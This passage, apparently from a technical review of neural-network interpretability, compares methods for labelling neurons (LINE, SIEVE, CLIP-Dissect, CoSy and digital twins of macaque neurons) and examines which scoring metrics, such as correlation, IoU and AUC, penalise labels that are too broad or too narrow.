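"Weightlifting" is a real improvement, and no ImageNet class has that name. The rest of the search was less useful: three proposals repeated labels already on the scoreboard, and every proposal after round 3 scored below the starting label, "pool table". The search also never returned to pool tables. If the neuron responds to both pool tables and weights, "weightlifting" describes only one of them, and "table-based exercise" combines them into a single concept that rarely occurs. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to pursue one promising direction and neglect the others. They recommend publishing the whole scoreboard, which at least lets readers see that "pool table" was also a candidate.

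In a search extended to 20 rounds on two scene networks, scores rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, then steadily until about the fifteenth, and improved little after that.

### Choosing and grading by similar scores

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. They used CoSy, which also scores labels with generated images. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that an image generated from the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. They also measured how strongly the neuron's activations on real photographs correlate with each photograph's similarity to the label, computed with SigLIP. The table gives the averages and includes two variants of LINE. One uses a different image generator, FLUX, and the other returns the best concept on the initial scoreboard without running the loop.

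| Method | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE without the loop | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The AUC is biased towards LINE because LINE chooses labels by how strongly SDXL's images activate the neuron, and the benchmark also uses SDXL's images to score those labels. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced SDXL with FLUX inside LINE, its AUC fell by 0.02 and its correlation barely changed, so sharing a generator explains a small part of LINE's lead. LINE with FLUX still scores higher than the older methods.

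The loop raises the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and on three of the six networks the correlation is higher without it. The extra rounds clearly find labels whose pictures activate the neuron more, but there is little evidence that these labels better predict its response to photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their choice of score, which is closely related to the AUC, and suggest that another score might work better.

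The variant without the loop also beats INVERT, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.82, even though both choose from the same ImageNet class names. Much of LINE's advantage therefore comes from selecting labels by average activation. On average, the language model writes the final label for only 25% of neurons, and the others keep a class name. The loop is most useful when the starting list is poor. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the initial list to a tenth of its size, the language model wrote the labels for up to 58% of neurons, and the AUC fell by at most 0.06.

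All the correlations are very low, with 0.047 corresponding to about 0.2% of the variation in activation. Joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the loop achieved. This would be expected if many of these neurons respond to several things, although Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that the three concepts are sometimes synonyms.

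Describe-and-Dissect's low AUC includes results on the two vision transformers that were affected by a bug in its published code. On the four convolutional networks, its AUC averages 0.83, close to INVERT's 0.84, and on the two scene networks it has the highest correlation of the four methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that its image crops cause the captioning model to produce vague phrases such as "various perched creatures".

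### Discarding labels that fail the test

LINE always returns the best label it finds, even if that label fits the neuron poorly. SIEVE, the method introduced in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, uses generated images to discard such labels. It also excludes neurons that do not respond selectively. By default, it keeps a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than 10 times its median activation.

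For each remaining neuron, SIEVE clusters the exemplars and takes two phrases per cluster from a fixed list. An image generator then draws each phrase. Let *x*₁, …, *xₙ* be the pictures, *a*(*xᵢ*) the neuron's activation, and *T* the level that only 1% of the probing images exceed. The activation rate is the share of pictures above that level:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a(x_i) > T]$$

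One ResNet-18 neuron received the hypotheses "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Both came from images that activate the neuron strongly, but the first had an activation rate of 0.26 and the second 0.98. SIEVE averages the rates of all the hypotheses, discards the hypotheses with below-average rates, and then averages the rates of the rest.

On a ResNet-50, the average activation rate is 72.9% without verification and 86.3% with it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* doesn't state how many hypotheses it rejects, but these figures imply a minimum. If a share *q* of the hypotheses was rejected and their average rate was *r*, then

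$$q = \frac{0.863 - 0.729}{0.863 - r}$$

If both averages start from the same hypotheses, *q* would be about 16% even if none of the rejected phrases' pictures had passed the threshold (*r* = 0). With a more plausible *r* of 0.5, it would be 37%. At least one plausible-looking label in six would then have failed, which is a good argument for testing labels before using them.

The 86.3% figure is a poor measure of how much better the surviving labels are, because discarding everything below average would raise any method's average, including that of CLIP-Dissect, which scores 57.9% without such a filter. The output neurons provide a fairer measure because their correct labels are known. For these neurons, verification raised the similarity between label and class name from 0.419 to 0.455. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.446 with the same word list, so the two methods are nearly equal on this measure.

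### Labels for neurons in a monkey's brain

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to real neurons in macaque monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. An experimenter can show a monkey only a limited number of pictures, so they used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from monkeys looking at natural images. A twin predicts how strongly each recorded neuron would respond to a new picture.

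The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both text and images, wrote a detailed caption for each image and used the captions to write a short description of what the neuron prefers. For neurons that are active even without a preferred stimulus, they did the same with the 15 least activating images to describe what suppresses the neuron. Unlike LINE, the procedure doesn't revise a description after testing it.

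Because their method relies on text to represent images, Lad and colleagues first checked the captions by having Imagen 4.0, an image generator, draw a picture from each one. The pictures were far more similar to the originals than to random images. Gemini's descriptions of V1 neurons included edges at particular angles, fine or coarse patterns, and contrast. Neuroscientists have known for decades that V1 detects these features. Its descriptions of V4 neurons included combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as a round, glossy, eye-like form.

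To validate a description, Gemini turned it into several prompts, Imagen drew them, and the twin predicted the neuron's response. A description says little about exactly where in the picture a feature should be, so a program also tried shifting, rotating and resizing each picture. Random images went through the same search as a control. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture reached the top or bottom 5% of responses to natural images:

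| Area | Goal | Neurons | Pictures from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate (top 5%) | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Suppress (bottom 5%) | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Activate (top 5%) | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Suppress (bottom 5%) | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control shows that moving and resizing a picture isn't enough for success, so the content of the descriptions matters. However, the success criterion is lenient. A neuron counts as a success if just one of its pictures passes, and the threshold is the top 5% of 1.2 million images, or 60,000 images, whereas the description came from the top 15. With a stricter threshold of the top 1%, the share for V4 falls to 84.4%, still far above the 0% for random images.

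In a second check, Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond alike to natural images also respond alike to the generated ones. Similarities between neurons on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. They suggest that language and image generators handle V1's features less well because a phrase like "a diagonal edge" doesn't specify an exact angle or width.

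The most important limitation is that all of these responses are the twins' predictions. The same twin selects the exemplars and scores the generated pictures. If it wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, the exemplars will show eyes, Gemini will label the neuron "eyes", and the generated pictures of eyes will pass the test. Recordings from a monkey looking at the generated pictures would remove this circularity.

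### Misdrawn concepts and labels that are too narrow

An image generator can fail to depict the concept in a label. In the LINE example, SDXL had trouble with "weighted axis", and for abstract concepts like this, the requested lighting and camera angle often dominated the picture. A low score may therefore mean that either the label or the image is wrong. The loop can't distinguish these cases, though a person can by looking at the images, and it moves on to concepts that are easier to draw.

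The problem is worse for specialised images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, for which the generated pictures had the wrong perspective and texture. SIEVE's activation rate fell from 84.4% on a network trained on ordinary scenes to 75.5% on this one. The rate for CLIP-Dissect's labels fell further, from 56.9% to 43.2%. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical images.

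The image generators SDXL and FLUX both produce stylised images, and a neuron may respond to the style. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also edited real photographs, using an image editor to remove only what the label names. When the editor removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell to almost zero. In other cases, the editor left the object in place or changed something else. A change in resolution could also lower the activation on its own. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that a person has to inspect the edited pictures.

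A label can also pass the test and still be too narrow. LINE's average activation favours such labels for a simple reason. Suppose that a broad concept *c* consists of narrower ones *c*₁, …, *cₘ*, which make up shares *p*₁, …, *pₘ* of its pictures. If *ā* is the average activation, then

$$\bar a(c) = \sum_k p_k \, \bar a(c_k) \le \max_k \bar a(c_k)$$

A neuron that responds to all dogs, and slightly more to spaniels, will be labelled "spaniel" if the language model proposes that label. This may be why the summary step, which looks for a broader concept, supplied only about 4% of the final labels in the 20-round search. SIEVE's activation rate doesn't reward the stronger response to spaniels, but it also doesn't penalise "spaniel" for leaving out other dogs.

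Generating pictures also doesn't prevent a neuron that detects stripes from being labelled "zebra". Pictures of zebras have stripes, so they activate the neuron and the label passes the test. Only a further experiment, such as generating a picture of a striped shirt or a zebra without stripes, would expose the error. MAIA can choose to run such an experiment. LINE might propose "stripes" in a later round, but would prefer it only if pictures of stripes activated the neuron more than the pictures of zebras did.

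These tests are slow. LINE takes between 381 and 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the network, and generating pictures took up 88% of the time in a timed run. At the 411 seconds measured for a scene ResNet-50, labelling the 2,048 neurons of its last layer one after another would take almost ten days. Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect in about four minutes. Bai and colleagues point out that their picture test can also choose among the best few labels from another method. A user could therefore label a whole network with CLIP-Dissect and generate pictures only for the neurons relevant to their question.

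## How to score a label: metrics and sanity checks

A good label has to fit the images that activate a neuron and exclude those that don't. Raters who see only the neuron's exemplars check the first condition, so they can accept "animal" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. A test with pictures generated from the label checks the second, so it can accept "spaniel" for the same neuron.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the evaluations from 19 studies in one notation, called NeuronEval. They then tested 18 metrics to see which penalise both overly broad and overly narrow labels.

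### Two vectors and a metric

NeuronEval treats an evaluation as a comparison of two lists of numbers. The activation vector *a* holds the neuron's activation for each image in the probing set. The concept vector *c* holds, for each image, the probability that the label applies. If two of three raters think an image shows a lamp, the image's entry in *c* for the label "lamp" is 2/3. A metric turns the two lists into one score. Evaluations differ in which metric and images they use, who or what fills in *c*, and whether each entry stands for an image, a pixel or a word.

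Many metrics need yes-or-no values. The evaluator then counts a fixed top share of the activations as "active" and rounds the entries of *c* to 0 or 1. Let *TP* be the number of images that activate the neuron and fit the label, *FN* the number that activate it without fitting, and *FP* the number that fit without activating it. Then

$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \mathrm{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

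Here, recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Papers that treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept swap the two terms, which is why the 2014 study of object detectors used "precision" for what this section calls recall.

When raters judge exemplars, they fill in *c* only for the active images, and the share of those images they accept is recall. Network Dissection takes *c* from human outlines, with one entry per pixel, and computes IoU. MILAN's main test doesn't fit the framework, because it compares a description with human-written sentences and never uses the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable because the tests assume that each neuron has one correct description.

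### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced another way to fill in *c* in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, and writes a short explanation. A second model, the simulator (also GPT-4), receives only the explanation and a passage of text. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token, and these predictions serve as *c*. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations:

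$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. This is the procedure that Oikarinen and Weng adapted to test their Linear Explanations.

Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 reached 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A neuron may be inactive on almost all text, so a random sample would contain few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of the most activating passages and random ones (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). This "top-and-random" sampling requires much less computing, but it biases the score.

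### A neuron that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron responds only to pets, so it is active on the first three. The table adds the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to their figures:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
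| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three active images show animals, and "dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

Most of the wrong labels described so far are too broad or too narrow in this sense. "Grass" is too broad for a neuron that responds to grass only near animals, and "lobster" is too narrow for one that also responds to wind instruments.

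### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

To test a metric, Oikarinen and colleagues take a neuron's correct concept vector and damage it in two ways. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable metric should give both damaged vectors a lower score than the correct one.

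Every metric is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a score counts as falling if it drops by more than 0.001. A metric passes if the score falls for over 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, units trained to detect features of birds, and output neurons of two GPT-2 models.

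| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, images ranked by label | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| AUC, images ranked by activation | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
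| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

These are averages for the real neurons. INVERT and CoSy use the AUC calculated by ranking images by activation. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on images that fit the label minus its average on the others. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, calculated by ranking the images by *c* and measuring precision and recall at every cutoff.

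The 45.7% for precision is roughly what chance would give, because removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it falls for about half of the neurons and rises for the rest. WPMI, the kind of score that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose labels, gave results that depended on its settings, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using it for evaluation.

The passing results vary more than the averages suggest. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing. A very strict activation threshold would explain this. If only five images count as active and all five belong to a class of 100 images, the IoU is 5/100 = 0.05. Removing half the labels leaves about 2.5/52.5 = 0.048, a drop so small that chance can easily raise the score instead. For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues defined the correct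 concept as the one with the highest IoU, which may favour IoU. The simulated neurons don't have this problem, and IoU passes there too.

Real labels aren't random subsets of one another, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet output neurons, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Recall still never fell, and correlation fell for 99.6% of neurons. The AUC that ranks images by label fell for 52%, compared with 17% with random labels, but still failed the test.

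### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing metrics fail only when the concept is rare, because images that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron then dominate the score.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for the 50 images of school buses in a set of 50,000 and 0 for the rest. One label fits only 25 of the bus images. Another fits all 50 and also 50 other images.

| Metric | Correct label | Too narrow (25 images) | Too broad (100 images) |
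|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC, images ranked by label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, images ranked by activation | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the narrow label, the 25 missed buses are among 49,975 images that the label doesn't fit. They raise that group's average activation by only 0.0005, so the mean activation difference hardly changes. The AUC that INVERT uses doesn't detect the error for the same reason. When the AUC ranks images by label instead, the 50 wrongly included images are too few among the 49,950 inactive ones to affect the score much.

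Top-and-random sampling makes correlation fail in a similar way. If an evaluator takes 25 buses and 25 random images, the chance of including at least one of the 50 images that the broad label wrongly covers is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. In the other samples, the broad label has a perfect correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated a concept of this frequency, and the score fell in only 2.7% of runs.

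There is evidence that this happened with the explanations of GPT-2's neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 on samples of five top and five random passages. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, then put these in sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

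Across 300 neurons, the explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. For example, one neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better explanation. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, which probably lowered recall. This lenient threshold can't explain the low precision, because it makes precision higher.

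### Metrics tested on neurons with known concepts

A metric could penalise damaged labels and still prefer a wrong concept to the right one. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct concept is known, mainly output neurons. They scored every pair of neuron and candidate concept, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. They summarised this as an AUPRC as well, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for guessing. The table shows two of the ten settings and the overall average:

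| Metric | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Classes and broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC, images ranked by activation | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
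| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

With only the 1,000 classes as candidate labels, nearly every metric works, because no candidate is a broader or narrower version of another. When Oikarinen and colleagues added about 400 categories such as "animal", with matching artificial neurons, recall's score as a metric fell from almost 1 to 0.08. The usual test, in which a method picks a class name for each output neuron, is therefore a poor test of whether the method's score can find the right level of generality.

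Correlation came first in both the sanity checks and this experiment, which makes it the best-supported choice. IoU beats precision by only 0.01 here, even though precision fails the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues think metrics using the full range of activations do better because a yes-or-no threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

Cosine similarity is nearly as good, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change its result drastically. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, a change that the next layer could easily cancel. According to their table, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 (their text gives 0.99 and 0.01), while no other metric changed. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts each list's mean before computing the cosine similarity between the two lists.

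### What a passing metric can miss

Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing their checks necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. One reason is that the checks use accurate yes-or-no labels for *c*. Cosine similarity passes the checks but did badly in CLIP-Dissect's comparison, where *c* came from CLIP. A biased source for *c* can also raise the score of a wrong label, such as "underwater" for a neuron that detects blue.

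The choice of probing set can also hide errors in a label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model. People confidently gave three incompatible descriptions of one coordinate of BERT's output, each based on a different collection of texts. A score computed on one collection therefore doesn't show whether a description holds on the others.

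### Separate images for labelling and scoring

Even a good metric overstates a label's quality if the evaluator computes it on the images used to choose the label. Yan and colleagues compare labelling to training in reverse, since it searches for a concept that matches a given neuron instead of a network that matches a given concept. Both searches select the candidate that scored best on one sample, and that score is partly luck.

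They also calculate how large the error can be. Suppose the method chooses among |*C*| candidates using *n* independently drawn images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 20,000 words, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.012. For IoU, *n* counts only the images that activate the neuron, fit the label or both. If there are 100 of these, *r* is 0.26. Cutting the list to 200 words would lower this only to 0.21, so more images of the concept help much more than a shorter list. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

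Accuracy had the smallest errors in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it fails both sanity checks. For a concept that appears in 0.1% of images, accuracy is easy to estimate because nearly every label scores close to 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring labels on images that were not used to choose them, and Linear Explanations does this. Network Dissection and the methods that search for formulas report the winning label's IoU on the same images used to select it, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. The excess should be largest for long formulas, because the search chooses among billions of them.

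### What the earlier evaluations still support

The crowd studies of the 2014 object detectors, Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all measured recall or something close to it. They are good evidence that the labels fit the images that activate the neurons most strongly. They don't show that other images that fit the labels also activate the neurons, and a method could have scored higher than others partly because it wrote broader phrases.

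A control in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment makes high ratings less impressive. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for BERT's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of random sentences. People can therefore describe the exemplars convincingly even when the direction has no special role.

Recall is cheap to measure because raters need to judge only the active images, and this is largely why researchers have relied on it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the first crowd study based on correlation, reports that filling in all of *c* for one description would cost about $600.

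Tests with generated pictures have the opposite bias. They set *c* to 1 for the generated pictures and 0 for every comparison photograph, including any that show the concept. A metric that penalises missing labels would then lower the scores of good descriptions, so CoSy uses AUC and mean activation difference, which missing labels barely affect. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, lists both among the measures used for language models too. SIEVE's activation rate is precision. A label that scores high on these tests may therefore still be too narrow.

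One remedy is to measure precision on generated pictures and recall on real exemplars, then combine them into an F1-score, as Huang and colleagues did for text. Another is to have a model fill in *c* for all the photographs and compute the correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues reported that such correlations were close to zero for LINE's labels, even though the labels' AUC scores were nearly perfect.

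## How well the labels match: comparisons between methods

Nearly every labelling method was introduced with a test in which it beat older methods, but these tests used different neurons, images and scores. Two studies have compared several methods on the same neurons. Both rank MILAN low and find CLIP-Dissect and INVERT close together. But the two studies give very different impressions of label quality. On the last block of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.95 out of 1 in one study and about 0.14 in the other.

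### CoSy: pictures generated from each label

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is the benchmark on which Zaigrajew and colleagues later tested LINE. To score a label, Kopf and colleagues use the image generator SDXL to make 50 pictures of what the label names. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs from the dataset the network was trained on through the network, then average each activation map to get one number per picture.

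Two scores then compare the generated pictures with the photographs. One is the AUC. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD), which CoSy divides by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations on the photographs:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

A MAD of 4 means that generated pictures of the label activate the neuron, on average, four standard deviations more than ordinary photographs do. The AUC reaches its maximum once every generated picture activates the neuron more than every photograph does, but the MAD keeps rising as the generated pictures activate it more strongly.

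The scores are useful only if networks respond similarly to generated pictures and real photographs. Kopf and colleagues tested two image generators and five prompts on 50 ImageNet classes. SDXL with the most detailed prompt produced the pictures most similar to real photographs, as measured by CLIP. In four ImageNet classifiers, generated pictures of a class activated that class's output neuron slightly more than real photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

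CoSy also tests whether its scores can separate right labels from wrong ones. For 50 output neurons in each classifier, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and a MAD between 6.5 and 13.1. Random class names had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 and a MAD close to 0. This is a fairly easy test, because a random class name is usually unrelated to the neuron. It doesn't show whether CoSy can detect a label that is slightly too narrow, the kind of error both scores tend to miss.

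The main comparison covers 50 randomly chosen neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common words plus the dataset's class names, and INVERT could use only one concept per label.

| Network | Dataset | MILAN, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, AUC | MILAN, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, MAD | INVERT, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
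| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks and ties on a fifth, but it also chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD on five of the six, and its average AUC over all six is slightly higher than INVERT's (0.89 against 0.88) because INVERT does badly on DINO. DINO was trained without class labels, so its neurons are less likely to match ImageNet's categories, which are the only labels INVERT can give them.

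MILAN's average AUC is 0.56, close to the 0.5 of a useless label. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this low score to phrases such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which SDXL can't draw well. They argue that a good label should be easy for a person to understand, so a label too abstract to draw is also a poor description. That is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could be exactly right for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, like the one CLIP-Dissect missed.

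Kopf and colleagues also scored labels at five depths in a ResNet-18 and added FALCON to the comparison. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well at every depth, while MILAN and FALCON stayed near an AUC of 0.5. Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers. Human raters, however, had found CLIP-Dissect's labels in this network's first block nearly as good as those in its last. One likely reason for the lower scores is that early neurons respond to colours and textures, which most photographs contain. A picture of "blue" then activates such a neuron little more than a random photograph does, even if "blue" fits all of the neuron's exemplars.

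### Estimating a correlation from a few hundred images

The second study, *Beyond Top Activations* (first version June 2025, final version 2026), used people instead of generated pictures. Earlier crowd studies had measured only recall, so Oikarinen and colleagues set out to measure correlation over all images.

The $600 estimate for one label assumes three raters for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at 0.4 cents per rating. Rating a random sample costs less, but the sample usually misses the concept. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no example of it, and without an example the sample cannot show whether the concept activates the neuron.

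The solution is to choose the images more cleverly. The correlation ρ is the average, over all *N* images, of

$$h_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Most images contribute very little to this average. The large contributions come from images that show a rare concept and also activate the neuron strongly. Importance sampling draws image *i* with a probability *qᵢ* that is higher for such images, then corrects for having favoured them by multiplying the image's contribution by 1/(*Nqᵢ*). The expected value of one draw is

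$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{h_i}{Nq_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i = \rho$$

so the estimate is right on average for any *q* that gives every image a chance. The choice of *q* affects only how much the estimate varies. It varies least when *qᵢ* is proportional to the size of *hᵢ*, because every draw then contributes an amount of the same size and draws differ only in sign.

Because *hᵢ* is unknown until the raters have answered, the study uses SigLIP to guess which images show the concept. It draws 80% of the sample according to these guesses and 20% uniformly at random from all images, in case SigLIP's guesses miss some. The uniform draws also keep each image's sampling probability *qᵢ* at or above 0.2/*N*, so no image can count for more than five times its normal weight.

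Suppose ten of 1,000 images contribute 50 each to the sum and the rest contribute nothing. The correlation is then 500/1,000 = 0.5. A uniform random sample of 20 images misses all ten 82% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and otherwise gives 2.5 or more. If SigLIP identifies the ten correctly, each has a probability of 0.8/10 + 0.2/1,000 = 0.0802 per draw and contributes 50/(1,000 × 0.0802) = 0.62 when drawn. About 16 of the 20 draws will be of these ten images, so the estimate is about 16 × 0.62/20 = 0.5, with a typical error of 0.06.

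According to *Beyond Top Activations*, using SigLIP to guide the sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, guided sampling reduced the average error from 68% to 9% of the true correlation for the concepts SigLIP recognised best. For concepts it could hardly recognise, the error was about 27% with or without this guidance.

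### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate means that raters wrongly mark far more images than they correctly mark. If 100 of 10,000 images show the concept, a rater will correctly mark about 77 of those and wrongly mark about 2,277 of the others.

The study therefore combines several ratings by Bayes' rule. Let η be the error rate and π the prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image. If *k* of *m* raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

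$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

One version uses a prior of 5% for every image. The other takes the prior from SigLIP, so it differs from image to image. With three raters and η = 0.23, the results are:

| Raters who say yes | Average | Majority vote | 5% prior | SigLIP prior, if SigLIP gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
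| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

With the 5% prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence, because mistakes are common and the concept is rare. With the SigLIP prior, a confident SigLIP prediction can outweigh the votes of two of the three people, so scores based on this prior partly reflect SigLIP's predictions.

To test both techniques, the researchers had nine raters each judge 600 images for each of ten ResNet-50 neurons, and compared the results with ImageNet's class labels. They estimate that the Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the full study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The full study used 180 images and three raters for each of 1,000 labels, which still leaves an expected error of 20% to 25% in a single label's correlation.

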